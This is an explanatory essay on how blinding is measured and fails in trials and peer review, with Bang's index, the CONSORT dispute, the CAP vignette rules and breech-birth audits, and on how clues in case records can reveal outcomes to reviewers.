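Defining the pattern by cut-offs can give a trial a better rating than another trial with fewer correct guesses. Cheon, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes*, used cut-offs to sort acupuncture trials into nine types. Under their rules, a trial with scores of 0.80 and −0.20 shows ideal wishful thinking, even though 65% of the guesses would be right in groups of equal size. A trial that scores 0.19 in both groups also counts as ideal, with about 60% right. Scores of 0.25 and 0 count as "possibly problematic", although only 56% of the guesses would be right in groups of equal size.

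A cut-off can also lead researchers to a conclusion based on only a few answers. The assessor in *Transcutaneous spinal cord stimulation combined with robotic-assisted body weight-supported treadmill training* answered "don't know" for 20 of 27 patients. For the other seven, she leaned towards "sham" six times and "active" once. Four of the six "sham" guesses were right, and the researchers concluded that she was not properly blinded in the sham group. It seems more likely that when she did guess, she tended to say "sham" regardless of which treatment the patient had received.

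In small trials, it is easy to mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence that blinding held. The therapist in the fibromyalgia trial made 57 firm guesses and got 35 right. Bang's index was 0.21 for the active group and 0.13 for the sham group, and Arroyo-Fernández and colleagues called the blinding satisfactory because neither score differed significantly from zero. But the two scores average 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.36, so the therapist may have known nothing or quite a lot. The therapist could have picked up clues, since the real current can redden the skin under the electrodes.

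### Late guesses, unequal groups and guarded answers

A guess made late in a trial may reflect how the patient fared. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50%, and an assessor to whom nothing has leaked guesses "drug" for every patient who recovers and "placebo" for everyone else. She will guess correctly for 50% of the patients on the drug and 70% of those on placebo. If the groups are equal in size, she will be right 60% of the time overall, and Bang's index will average 0.20 across the two groups.

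IMS III shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. Patients whose assessor guessed their treatment correctly had better disability scores if they had the procedure and worse scores if they had only the drug. The assessors may have known the treatment and scored the procedure's patients more generously, or they may have scored everyone fairly and then guessed "procedure" for patients who were doing well. They gave improvement in symptoms as a reason for 60% of their guesses, which favours the second explanation. But guessing from recovery can beat chance only if the procedure helped or if the assessors' view of who had recovered was already biased. Collecting guesses before the assessment would have helped to settle the question.

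Unequal groups cause a different problem by changing the score an assessor can get by luck. IMS III assigned two patients to the procedure for every one it assigned to the drug alone. An assessor who knew this and guessed "procedure" at random two-thirds of the time would be right in 5 out of 9 cases, or 56%, close to the assessors' actual 58%. An assessor who always guessed "procedure" would have been right 66% of the time.

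Van der Ende and colleagues doubt that the assessors used the ratio, since they guessed "procedure" for only 55% of patients. At that rate, chance alone would give about 52% correct. A better reply is to compare the groups directly. The assessors guessed "procedure" for 60.2% of the patients who had it and 45.8% of those who did not. This difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 24) doesn't depend on how many patients are in each group. It equals both Petroff's index and the average of Bang's two scores, so by either measure the guesses were better than chance.

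People may also hide what they have worked out. James's team, whose index treats "don't know" as the best answer, warned in 1996 that respondents might notice this and say "don't know" even when they had a treatment in mind. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* adds that some may say it to appear balanced. Making people choose a treatment removes that option, and so does asking those who answer "don't know" for a best guess. Neither method detects an evaluator who looked up the answer and guesses wrongly on purpose, so an organisation with reason to suspect this needs checks that don't rely on guesses.

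### The dispute over whether to test at all

CONSORT, the checklist that medical journals use for reports of randomised trials, used to cover the results of blinding tests. The 2001 version included the item "If done, how the success of blinding was evaluated". *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (Sackett, 2007) quoted the item when there were already plans to drop it, and the 2010 version left it out.

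David Sackett, the best-known critic of these tests, called them a "mug's game". His main example, as Webster and colleagues retell it, was a trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone for preventing strokes. The doctors expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they guessed that the patients who did well had received it. Aspirin turned out to be more effective. The doctors' guesses reflected their expectations and their patients' results, so a researcher who took them as a measure of blinding would have misread them.

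The statistician Stephen Senn went further in *Turning a blind eye* (2004), writing that in a successful trial "there should be unblinding through efficacy". If a drug cures people, many of them will correctly conclude that they got the drug, and that shouldn't count against the trial.

Webster and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They contrast a patient who feels better and infers that she got the real antidepressant with one who notices a dry mouth, infers the same thing, and then feels better because she believes it. Only the second patient's belief biases the trial, but both patients would make the same guess when asked. Webster and colleagues therefore propose asking people why they guessed as they did.

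They reject the idea that mistaken guesses are useless. If Sackett's doctors had different beliefs about the two groups, those beliefs could have distorted the results even though they were wrong. If they believed the same about both groups, their beliefs didn't distort the results. This reply is convincing when the belief comes before the measurement. But if a doctor changes her mind after a patient has had a stroke, her new belief can't have caused the stroke, and her late guess would still count towards the difference between the groups.

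A trial of vitamin C for colds shows why it is useful to ask participants to guess their treatment. The vitamin pills tasted sour and the placebo tasted sweet, so some participants worked out which they had. Vitamin C seemed to help overall, but not among the people who remained blinded. Without a guess test, readers would have believed the overall result. However, people whose colds cleared up quickly might have guessed "vitamin C" for that reason, and excluding them would make the vitamin look less effective than it was.

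CONSORT 2025 did not bring the item back. Its explanation, EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, repeats the objection that people questioned at the end of a trial often know how the patient fared, but asks researchers who run a test anyway to report it completely, with its limitations. The objection is a good reason not to rely on a single question at the end of a trial, but a weaker reason not to ask evaluators early or have them explain their guesses.

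### Adapting the test to a hidden outcome

To test for outcome leakage, the researcher replaces the treatment groups with cases that ended well and cases that ended badly. In the earlier example, a night-time call to relatives appears in 60% of the bad cases and 20% of the good ones. Reviewers who guess "bad" whenever they see a call and "good" otherwise will be right about 60 of 100 bad cases and 80 of 100 good ones. Bang's index is then 0.20 for the bad cases and 0.60 for the good ones, averaging 0.40. If the reviewers treat their guesses as certain, this average is also the difference in belief that produces bias. Multiplying it by the 30-point gap between ratings of good and bad outcomes gives the same 12 points of bias as before.

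A trial decides by lot who gets the drug, so nothing about a patient beforehand can predict the treatment, and an average of zero is the right standard for guesses made before the treatment has any effect. Nobody assigns outcomes at random, so the standard here is how well people guess from the decision-time information alone, and the researcher needs a second set of guesses to measure that:

*leak = average of Bang with the whole packet − average of Bang with decision-time information only*

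If half the cases ended badly, the earlier figures of 80% correct from the whole packet and 70% from the decision-time information give averages of 0.60 and 0.40, so the leak is 0.20.

The researcher can randomly assign each reviewer to one version, or ask the same reviewers to guess twice, first when they reach the decision and again after reading the rest of the packet. Asking the same people twice removes differences in skill between the groups, but they may stick to their first answer, which would hide a leak, or search the remaining pages for the outcome, which would exaggerate it.

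In either design, reviewers should rate the decision before being asked about the outcome, because the question may prompt them to look for clues. But a reviewer who has just given a low rating may then guess that the case ended badly. This is a version of Sackett's problem, and comparison with the benchmark corrects for much of it if both groups rate the decision before they guess. Alternatively, other people can do the guessing, so the reviewers never hear the question.

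Asking "How likely is it that this patient died within 30 days?" is more useful than asking for a yes or no, because the researcher can put the percentages straight into the model of bias. Suppose reviewers with the whole packet give an average of 65% for patients who died and 40% for those who lived, while reviewers with only the decision-time information give 55% and 45%. The gap is 25 points with the whole packet and 10 without it. The leak accounts for the extra 15 points, which produce 4.5 points of bias if ratings of good and bad outcomes differ by 30. Reviewers should also say what led them to their answer and whether they recognised the case. For a manuscript, the question might be whether the main hypothesis held up, and for a reasoning trace, whether the final answer was right.

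The choice of cases matters as much as the unequal groups did in IMS III. If 72% of the reviewed cases ended badly, a reviewer who always guesses "bad" will be right 72% of the time without reading anything. Comparing guesses for good and bad cases corrects for this but hides any general tendency to guess "bad", so the researcher should report Bang's index for each group as well as the average.

The test also needs more cases than most panels see. If one group of reviewers guesses correctly for 80% of 200 cases and another for 70% of 200, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Ten people reading each of 20 cases would make the same number of guesses but provide much less information, because one revealing note could sway all ten readers of a packet. Hospital staff who discuss ten cases a month can't measure a leak of this size. But if several reviewers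 give the same phone call as the reason for their guesses, the clerk will know what to remove next time.

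## How often blinding is checked and how often it fails

Most researchers who run a blinded trial never report whether the blinding held. In two surveys that sampled trials from several fields, those who did report it reported failure more often than success. The blinding in those trials concealed the treatment allocation, and in the studies of peer review it concealed who had written the manuscript. None of these studies asked anyone to guess an outcome, so their rates are only indirect evidence about outcome leakage.

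### Surveys of trials in general

Fergusson, Glass and colleagues (2004), in a paper also titled *Turning a blind eye*, examined a random sample of 191 placebo-controlled trials published in nine leading medical and psychiatric journals from 1998 to 2001. Fifteen trials (8%) gave any information about whether the blinding had worked. Nine of those reported that it was imperfect, five reported that it was successful, and one gave figures without a verdict. Three of the five reports of success included no data, and Fergusson's team found the other two debatable after checking the figures. Only four trials assessed blinding among both the patients and the investigators or outcome assessors.

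The survey also found that about half of the general medical trials and a third of the psychiatric ones explained how the placebo matched the treatment. Of the 51 general medical trials that did, 46 mentioned appearance but only 9 mentioned taste, the property that gave away the vitamin C pills.

Senn made his remark about "unblinding through efficacy" in a reply to this survey. Fergusson's team calls a trial double-blind only if patients, investigators and assessors stay unaware of the allocation throughout, which Senn called quite wrong. The dispute affects the count of nine "imperfect" trials, because some of them may simply have tested drugs that worked.

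A larger survey by Hróbjartsson and colleagues found even fewer tests, in 31 of 1,599 blinded trials (2%), and most of those tests covered only the patients, according to the review article *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain*. *The risk of unblinding was infrequently and incompletely reported* counted any explicit report on the risk of unblinding and found one in 24 (8%) of 300 blinded trials indexed in 2010. Of those 24 trials, 16 described the blinding as compromised and 8 as intact. According to Webster and colleagues, between 2% and 24% of trials report on the success of blinding.

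Many researchers do not blind outcome assessors, or do not say whether they did. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined trials from 2010 in which some of the people involved knew the treatment. Of the 125 trials that needed someone to assess outcomes, researchers reported blinding the assessor in only 33 (26%) and did not state whether they had in 64. They blinded the assessors in 15 of the 21 trials that used independent assessors, who had no other involvement with the patients, but in only 6 of the 25 where assessors also provided care. A hospital that wants outcome-blind reviews can similarly choose an outside physician, who is less likely to have heard how the patient fared.

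### Why the published tests are not a fair sample

Fergusson's survey can't show how often blinding fails in trials generally, because 177 of its 191 trials didn't report whether blinding had worked. Five reported success and nine reported problems, so blinding could have held in anywhere from 3% to 95% of the sample.

Trials with a published test of blinding are probably not a random sample, so they may be a poor guide to the rest. Researchers who worry about a drug's side effects have more reason to ask patients what they think they took, and those who get an embarrassing answer have a reason to leave it out of the paper. The old CONSORT item asked for the result of a test only "if done", so readers could not tell whether researchers had skipped the test or left out its result.

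These two habits distort the reported failure rate in opposite directions. Suppose 80 of 1,000 trials report a test of blinding, and 48 of those report that blinding failed, which is close to what Fergusson's team found. The same published results could come from very different true failure rates. If worried researchers test more, blinding may have failed in only 300 of the 1,000 trials, with a test reported in 16% of those 300 and under 5% of the rest. If researchers hide bad results, blinding may have failed in 800 trials, with a test reported in 6% of those 800 and 16% of the rest.

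### Differences between fields

Surveys of single fields have found higher rates of checking, though still well under half. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* cites a count for antidepressants. *Blinding and sham control methods in trials* covers physical, psychological and self-management treatments for pain. *Control Conditions in Randomized Trials of Psychedelics* (Nayak, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of psychedelic drugs from 1940 to 2020. Giroday (2026) discusses a newer review by Diana Orsini, Josh Rosenblat and colleagues in a University of Toronto article, *Psychedelics ‘promising but not prime time,’ say researchers*.

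| Field | What the survey covered | Checked blinding | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | 154 placebo-controlled trials | 16 (10%) | Patients and assessors were unlikely to work out the allocation |
| Non-drug treatments for pain | 150 control treatments meant to blind patients | 35 (23%) | Four studies reported failure |
| Psychedelics, 1940–2020 | 81 blinded studies | 14 (17%) | Blinding was generally poor |
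| Psychedelics, newer review | 112 trials | 33 (29%) | Blinding failed for over 90% of participants in trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca |

The evidence on antidepressants conflicts. Judging by the count in the table, blinding seems to have mostly held, but *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the success of blinding* (2022) concluded that it failed among both participants and investigators. The two reviews may have included different trials or used different standards. If people guess their treatment correctly slightly more often than chance, a reviewer who pools many trials can detect the difference and call it a failure, while another may decide that blinding held because most people still had little idea which treatment was given. Only four placebo-controlled trials of antipsychotics tested blinding, and side effects revealed the treatment in all four.

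In acupuncture studies, whether blinding appears to have failed depends heavily on the measure. *Blinding Measured*, a review of 54 studies with 4,783 patients, found that Bang's index averaged 0.34 for real acupuncture and −0.20 for the sham. Most patients in the real group guessed correctly, and patients in the sham group also leaned towards guessing "real". The real group's score alone suggests that blinding failed, but the average of the two scores is only 0.07, which means that between 53% and 54% of guesses were right if the groups were equal in size. The review judged that 33 of the 54 studies (61%) might be adequately blinded.

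The average hides large differences between trials. Petroff and colleagues describe one acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients in the real group and 36 of 45 in the sham group thought they had the real treatment, so their guesses did not indicate which group they were in. In another trial, the team's index was 0.64, equivalent to 82% correct guesses in groups of equal size. They also show why trials of procedures are hard to compare. In their own heart trial, 60% of patients at the two busiest hospitals answered "don't know" straight after the procedure, compared with 99% in another trial, ORBITA, although Petroff's team thinks the blinding was equally good in both.

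Blinding is especially hard in psychedelic trials because an ordinary dose alters a person's consciousness and an inert placebo does not. Nayak's team found that 49 of the 80 studies with a drug control used only an inert placebo. Another 16 used only an active comparator, a drug with effects of its own, which may be harder to tell apart from the psychedelic. Orsini says that blinding failed for up to 85% of participants in placebo-controlled trials of MDMA, and that this concern was part of why the US Food and Drug Administration rejected MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder in 2024.

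Smaller doses are much harder to identify. In a trial of LSD microdoses that Nayak and colleagues summarise, nobody who took 6.5 micrograms guessed that they had received a hallucinogen, and only 2 of 20 did after 13 micrograms. *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception* describes a study in which people took a placebo, 10 micrograms and 20 micrograms in separate sessions. They chose from three answers, so random guesses would be right a third of the time.

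| What they received | Correct at the end of the session | Correct at the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 63% | 70% |
| 10 micrograms | 38% | 50% |
| 20 micrograms | 61% | 73% |

The participants could recognise the placebo and the larger dose, but their guesses about the smaller dose were not clearly better than chance. They identified all three more accurately at the end of the study, probably because they could then compare the sessions.

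### Whether failed blinding changed the results

A blinding failure matters only if what people learn affects their judgments or the patients' health. Webster and colleagues compare two trials of zinc for colds. In the first, zinc caused more side effects than the placebo, the blinding failed, and zinc seemed to shorten the colds. In the second, the blinding held and zinc made no difference. One would expect these results if belief had produced the benefit in the first trial, although two trials can differ in many other ways.

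Larger comparisons are less consistent. Kahan and colleagues cite reviews in which unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. Those assessors knew the treatment outright, so a partial leak would presumably cause less exaggeration. But *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* notes that some reviews have found important effects of blinding and others have not. It also cites two analyses of antidepressants in which side effects did not increase the difference between drug and placebo.

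In the acupuncture review, 70% of the studies that might be adequately blinded had a positive result, compared with 62% of the rest. If poor blinding were producing most of the positive results, we would expect the rest to have the higher rate. However, the comparison covers only 54 studies, and the cut-offs used to sort them can put a trial in the wrong class.

Failed blinding can also make a treatment look worse. Fergusson's team points out that patients who realise they are on placebo may seek treatment elsewhere. If they then improve, the difference between the groups shrinks.

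### Reviewers who recognise the author

Some journals hide authors' names from referees so that referees don't favour well-known authors. Justice and colleagues (1998) tested this practice in a randomised trial at several biomedical journals. Masking succeeded in 68% of cases (95% confidence interval 58% to 77%), though the rate at one journal was much higher, at 90%.

A 32% failure rate is worse than it may sound beside the results of guess tests in trials, because those results include lucky guesses. A referee who has no idea who wrote a paper will almost never name the right person by luck, but an assessor who has no idea which of two treatments a patient received will be right half the time. If 32% of assessors knew the treatment and the rest guessed at random, 66% of all guesses would be correct, compared with 58% in the IMS III stroke trial.

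Masking worked least well for widely known authors, the group it was mainly meant for. Their odds of being successfully masked were only 0.3 times those of other authors. For example, if masking worked for 75% of manuscripts by other authors, it would work for about 47% of those by widely known authors. The estimate is imprecise, and the 47% could be anywhere from 23% to 71%.

Justice's team found that masking did not improve the quality of reviews, as rated by editors and authors, even for manuscripts where the masking had worked. They suggest that the difficulty of masking well-known authors may have contributed to this. The result is also weak evidence about favouritism, because a referee can write a thorough, useful review and still be too generous to a famous colleague.

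Cho and colleagues (1998) tried to find out why masking works better at some journals. They had previously found a higher success rate at a journal that routinely masked manuscripts, so they surveyed reviewers at three journals with a long-standing masking policy and four without one. The policy made no clear difference to the success rate, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.8, so a substantial effect remains possible.

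The share of time that reviewers spent on research was their only characteristic that clearly predicted whether masking succeeded. Those who spent more were harder to mask, with an odds ratio of 1.01. This ratio probably applies to each percentage point of a reviewer's time. If so, someone who spends 70% of her time on research has about 1.6 times the odds of recognising the author as someone who spends 20%. Cho's team suggests that less experienced reviewers might be easier to mask, but doesn't know how using them would affect the quality of the reviews.

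### From treatments and authors to outcomes

People identify a hidden treatment most reliably when they can feel its effects. This explains much of why blinding fails more often with a full dose of psilocybin than with a sham acupuncture needle. A physician who reads a medical record has no such evidence, so the 90% failure rate in psychedelic trials is a poor guide to how often she will work out that a patient died. She is more like the referee, who has only a text and knowledge of the field.

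Even the referee's 32% can't serve as an estimate for hidden outcomes. Topic and style may identify a famous author, but they don't reveal whether a patient died. However, there are often only two possible outcomes, compared with thousands of authors, so a clue far too vague to identify an author could still indicate that a death was much more likely than a recovery.

It isn't clear whether outcomes should be easier or harder to hide than treatments. They should be harder to hide in one respect, because trial researchers can design a placebo to look and taste like the drug, whereas nobody writes nursing notes to read the same whether the patient lives or dies. But a clerk can remove everything written after the decision, while a trial researcher can't remove side effects, such as dry mouth, that can reveal who got the drug.

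Two patterns in these studies probably do apply to hidden outcomes. First, expertise makes blinding harder. A hospital can't easily avoid this, because a reviewer needs clinical experience to judge the decision, and that same experience tells her why a nurse might call a patient's daughter at 4:40 in the morning. Second, people guess better once they can compare cases, as the LSD participants did at the end of their study. A physician who reads twenty packets from the same ward may notice that some stop abruptly and others end with a follow-up appointment, which she could easily miss if she read only one.

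## What case records give away

A medical record contains unintended clues to the patient's outcome, such as how often staff took blood or the date of the last entry. The fullest account of an attempt to remove clues from written cases comes from CAP, a British trial of screening for prostate cancer. The reviewers knew that every man had died, and the fact hidden from them was which arm of the trial he belonged to. But they worked from written cases, as a hospital's reviewers do, and they said which details had helped them guess the arm.

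### The CAP screening trial

More than 550 general practices in England and Wales took part in CAP, with over 415,000 men aged 50 to 69. Practices in the intervention arm invited men for a single test of PSA, a protein whose level in the blood often rises in prostate cancer. Practices in the control arm gave their usual care. To find out whether the invitation saved lives, the researchers had to determine which men had died of prostate cancer. A doctor with strong views on screening might judge the cause of death differently for a man who had been invited, so the researchers hid which arm each man was in.

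*Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death* (Williams, Hill and colleagues, 2015) describes how doctors judged causes of death in a prostate cancer trial. Trained researchers read each man's hospital records and wrote a short vignette covering his diagnosis, treatment, the course of the cancer, his other illnesses and the end of his life. Up to four doctors from a committee of ten read the vignette independently and chose one of five verdicts, from "definite" prostate cancer death to "definitely not". They also guessed the man's trial arm, with "unsure" as a third option, and gave their reasons.

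The first rules for writing vignettes mostly banned revealing words. Writers could not mention screening, a research nurse or ProtecT, a linked treatment trial that recruited men whose cancer was found by a PSA test. They replaced "active monitoring", ProtecT's own term, with "conservative treatment". They also left out who had referred a man and any other trial he had joined, because being in another trial implied he was not in ProtecT.

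The reviewers still found clues to which arm of the trial a man was in. If he had no symptoms when doctors diagnosed his cancer, the trial's test had probably found it, but symptoms or advanced disease made that unlikely. A vignette with no PSA test suggested the control arm. A PSA result shortly before a biopsy, or a series of readings at regular intervals, looked like the study's own schedule.

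In January 2011, after the trial's monitoring committee asked whether the blinding was good enough, the writers stopped describing a man's symptoms at diagnosis or how he had come to see a doctor. In June they added four more rules:

- Leave age at diagnosis out of the summary, because men whose cancer the trial's test had found were 50 to 69, while control men could be older.
- Give only the PSA reading at diagnosis and the last three, plus any that mattered medically, because men under active monitoring had very frequent tests.
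- Take "PSA at diagnosis" from the reading closest to the diagnosis, usually at the biopsy, and not from the screening clinic.
- Give the month and year of early tests and treatments, not the exact date, because screened men often went through the same steps in the same order.

The next table compares 510 guesses about vignettes written before January 2011 with 589 about vignettes written after June. Bang's index is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones.

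| Vignettes | True arm | Correct | Incorrect | Unsure | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Intervention | 21% | 46% | 33% | −0.25 |
| Before | Control | 68% | 2% | 30% | 0.66 |
| After | Intervention | 9% | 46% | 45% | −0.37 |
| After | Control | 46% | 6% | 48% | 0.40 |

The average of the two arms' scores fell from about 0.21 to 0.02. If the arms are equal in size and each "unsure" counts as half right, this is equivalent to a fall from about 60% correct to 51%. After the change, reviewers answered "control" for 46% of the men in each arm, so that answer was unrelated to a man's true arm. They answered "intervention" for 9% of intervention men and 6% of control men, so that answer was only weakly related to the true arm.

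Taken alone, the control arm's score of 0.40 would still count as failed blinding under the usual cut-off, but it is high only because reviewers said "control" so often. This was sensible, since the records of about 59% of men in the intervention arm looked like those of control men. These men either didn't respond to the invitation or never received one because their doctor had excluded them.

Some of the early vignettes were also much more revealing than the average suggests. At first, reviewers answered "intervention" for 21% of intervention men and 2% of control men. If the arms were the same size, about 91% of those "intervention" answers would be right, compared with 60% after the new rules. The leak was therefore concentrated in a minority of vignettes, much as it was concentrated among the very confident assessors in the IMS III stroke trial.

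The reviewers' reasons suggest that the lack of a PSA test had been the most important clue. Before the change, they cited it when they answered "control" for 31% of control men and 21% of intervention men. Afterwards, the figures were 10% and 11%. The new definition of "PSA at diagnosis" may explain this, since some control men had their first PSA test only after referral. Reviewers cited advanced disease or a high PSA more often than before, but about equally in the two arms (23% and 21%), so this clue no longer helped them tell the arms apart.

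The new rules may not explain all of the improvement. Reviewers had answered "control" for 8% of control men because those men had never been diagnosed with prostate cancer, and this share fell to 1% even though no new rule dealt with that clue. The later vignettes described different deaths, and perhaps fewer of them involved men without a diagnosis.

The rules don't seem to have hindered the reviewers much. Their average scores were the same as before, at 8.7 out of 10 for the quality of the vignettes and 4.5 out of 5 for confidence in their verdicts. Writing a vignette also took less time. However, reviewers wouldn't miss a detail they didn't know had been left out, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether any verdict was wrong. The vignettes still included the stage of the cancer and the PSA level, since nobody could judge the cause of death without them.

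A similar committee had more trouble with redacted records. In PIVOT, a trial that assigned 731 men with prostate cancer to surgery or observation, staff removed references to the treatment before three committee members read the notes. *Ascertaining cause of death among men* (Barry, Andriole and colleagues, 2013) reports that the three guessed the treatment correctly in 68%, 76% and 74% of the cases they were asked about. According to Williams and colleagues, the staff couldn't always remove subtle clues in PSA readings and scans, because the committee needed that information to reach an accurate verdict.

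This doesn't prove that vignettes hide more than redacted records do, because removing the prostate drastically changes a man's later PSA readings, whereas an invitation that most men never took up often changes nothing. But redaction has a limit that better proofreading won't fix. Under the *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the Danish Palliative Care Trial (DanPaCT)*, students delete every paragraph that could reveal a patient's group, such as one about being satisfied with the palliative care team. This deals with mentions, as CAP's first rules did, but CAP's reviewers still guessed from what was missing and from the order of events.

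### Asking reviewers whether the baby died

In two audits of breech births, in which the baby comes out bottom or feet first, reviewers had to guess the outcome. Both audits compared babies who died with similar babies who survived.

Krebs, Langhoff-Roos and Bodker (2002), in *Are intrapartum and neonatal deaths in breech delivery at term potentially avoidable?*, studied 12 deaths and 23 survivors in Denmark. Eleven obstetricians read an account of each pregnancy and birth that ended when the baby had been delivered as far as the navel. They assessed the care and said whether they thought the baby had died and whether a death, if there was one, could have been avoided. Most of the eleven thought the baby had died in 5 of the 12 cases where it had (42%) and in 2 of the 23 where it had survived (9%).

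The obstetricians' majority vote was right about 26 of the 35 babies (74%), while always answering "survived" would have been right about 66%. Bang's index averages 0.33 (42% minus 9%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.63. A single obstetrician may have done better or worse than the majority.

The obstetricians could have scored 0.33 without a leak. The accounts stopped before anybody knew whether the baby would live, so the obstetricians may have guessed from facts that the delivery team also had, such as poor growth in the baby or pre-eclampsia in the mother. In that case, 0.33 estimates the benchmark score for guessing from information available at the time of the decision. If the writer of the accounts knew the outcomes, part of the score could also have come from hints in the wording.

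Whatever the obstetricians suspected, they judged care during labour and delivery suboptimal about equally often for babies who died (25%) and babies who survived (26%). They criticised care during pregnancy more often when the baby had died (17% compared with 4%), but those percentages represent only 2 babies and 1 baby.

Because the account stopped when the baby was born as far as the navel, reviewers couldn't judge how the team delivered the head. In a breech birth the head comes last, and this can be the most dangerous part. A later Norwegian audit recorded a difficult delivery of the head in four of the deaths it studied. Cutting the account to hide the outcome can therefore also remove the decision that most needs review.

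That Norwegian audit, *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery* (Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues, 2019), covered 19 hospital births in which the baby died and 29 in which it survived. Two of the team read the full hospital records. Two obstetricians from other hospitals read detailed summaries that included the fetal heart traces, the birthweight and an account of the delivery, but nothing about the baby's condition afterwards. They looked for departures from the guidelines, judged whether the care was suboptimal and predicted whether the baby had died.

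This is nearly the ideal test of outcome leakage, but Bjellmo and colleagues don't report how often the predictions were right or give the outside pair's ratings separately. All four obstetricians met and jointly agreed that care had been suboptimal in 37% of the deaths and 7% of the survivors. The team counts the blinded review as a particular strength of the study, yet two of the four obstetricians knew every outcome. The difference between the two rates could reflect worse care, outcome bias or both. The team offers its data on reasonable request, so someone could still compare the two pairs' ratings if the original questionnaires survive.

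To compare their Norwegian results with the Danish ones, Bjellmo and colleagues add together the Danish criticisms of pregnancy care and of delivery. Care was judged suboptimal in a similar share of deaths in Denmark and Norway (42% and 37%), but in a much larger share of survivors in Denmark (30% compared with 7%). The Norwegian team suggests that care had improved since the Danish births, which took place between 1982 and 1992. Another possibility is that knowing a baby had survived made the two Norwegian reviewers more lenient about how it was born. The numbers are too small to decide (7 of 23 Danish survivors and 2 of 29 Norwegian ones), but better care should have lowered the rate among the deaths as well.

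### Tests, times and transfers

Doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so a thick record can suggest a bad outcome before anyone reads the results. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) counted record entries for 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic in New York. Patients whose disease was graded a constant threat to life, on the scale anaesthetists use, had laboratory results on 5 times as many days as healthy patients and medication orders on nearly 7 times as many. The scale measures illness, not survival, so these figures can't show how well the thickness of a record predicts death.

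Tests that nobody ordered can also be informative. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a study of prediction from blood tests, notes that doctors often order a test because they already suspect something, and that the pattern of missing tests may carry clinical information.

The time of day at which a test was done can also give away the outcome. Hospital staff usually take blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A sample taken at another hour suggests that somebody was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* cites evidence that the hour at which a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. A clerk who blacks out an alarming result but leaves the time of the test may therefore leave the more revealing information in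 the record.

Only tests ordered after the decision leak the outcome, and a clerk can remove them without making the decision harder to judge. Earlier tests show how worried the doctor was, so the reviewer should see them.

CAP's remedy of showing only a few readings would lose more useful information on a hospital ward. CAP's committee had to determine what a man died of, and a few PSA levels were usually enough. A reviewer judging whether a doctor missed a warning may need every reading, because the warning may have been a pulse that rose a little each hour.

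Replacing exact dates with months would be worse still, since minutes can matter to decisions on a ward. Ninis, Phillips and colleagues (2005), in *The role of healthcare delivery in the outcome of meningococcal disease*, found a better compromise by copying each child's vital signs, test results and treatments onto charts that counted the hours from arrival at hospital. A reviewer of such a chart can see that a test took place in hour 14 and that treatment came two hours later, but not that it was 4:40 in the morning. The time of day does matter to a fair judgment, because fewer senior doctors are usually on duty at night, so the person preparing the chart could add who was available.

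A transfer to intensive care after the decision strongly suggests that the patient got worse, but the lack of one is harder to interpret. Ninis and colleagues note that many children with meningococcal disease, a fast-moving bacterial infection, die before anyone can move them to a specialist unit. The record of a child who was never transferred may therefore describe a mild illness or a very rapid death.

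How a patient reached hospital can be just as revealing without being a leak. In *Why Children with Severe Bacterial Infection Die* (Launay, Gras-Le Guen and colleagues, 2014), two experts judged the early care of 114 French children without knowing the outcome. Six of the ten children whose first medical contact was a mobile emergency team died, compared with 15 of the other 104. An expert who read that an emergency team had gone to the child's home therefore had good reason to expect a death. But this was not a leak, because everyone involved knew at the time that the French service sends these teams to the most severely ill patients.

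Removing this clue would undermine the review, because the experts have to judge what each doctor could have done, and an emergency team can do things that a general practitioner can't. The clue also doesn't seem to have made the experts harsher. They found fault with 7% of the mobile teams' care and 33% of the general practitioners' care, though the teams may have been better at treating such children.

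### Where the record stops

The last page of a full hospital record usually reveals the outcome. Deleting the death certificate doesn't help much, because the entries still stop around the time the patient died. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* looked at people with advanced lung cancer whose deaths were missing from an American database of health records. For 39% of them, the last recorded activity fell within a month of the death, and for 74%, within four months. The researchers concluded that the lack of further activity was a sign of a death that the database had missed.

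A reviewer can make the same inference, so whoever prepares the records has to decide where each one will end. *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* describes a review of 4,000 sampled admissions to English hospitals. The researchers avoided choosing cases by outcome, and they cut each record after seven days if the patient stayed longer. A fixed limit hides anything that happened after day 7. But if a patient dies on day 3, the record ends there, and unless its last pages describe plans to go home, the reviewer will probably guess that the patient died.

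Cutting every record at the moment of the decision avoids this if the review concerns only one decision. When it concerns many, the preparer can release the record in stages. Ninis's team did this for 143 children who died of meningococcal disease and 355 who survived it. Four specialists saw what was known in the first hour, diagnosed the child and recommended treatment. An assistant wrote down their answer before they saw the next hour's information. The researchers counted a failure when the hospital acted more than an hour later than the panel had advised. The panel did not learn whether the child had survived until it had recorded all its scores.

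If a child died in the ninth hour, the chart presumably ended there, and the panel would have known. But it had already given its answers for hours one to eight, so the death could not affect them. The scoring also left less room for bias, because the panel had to say what it would do before finding out what the hospital did. The method is laborious, since somebody has to copy out every reading for every hour and four specialists have to review them.

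Neither this study nor the French one asked the reviewers to guess the outcome, although the hourly method is well suited to such a test. If, after each hour of the record, the panel had also estimated the child's chance of dying as a percentage, the estimates would have shown when the outcome became apparent and which entry revealed it.

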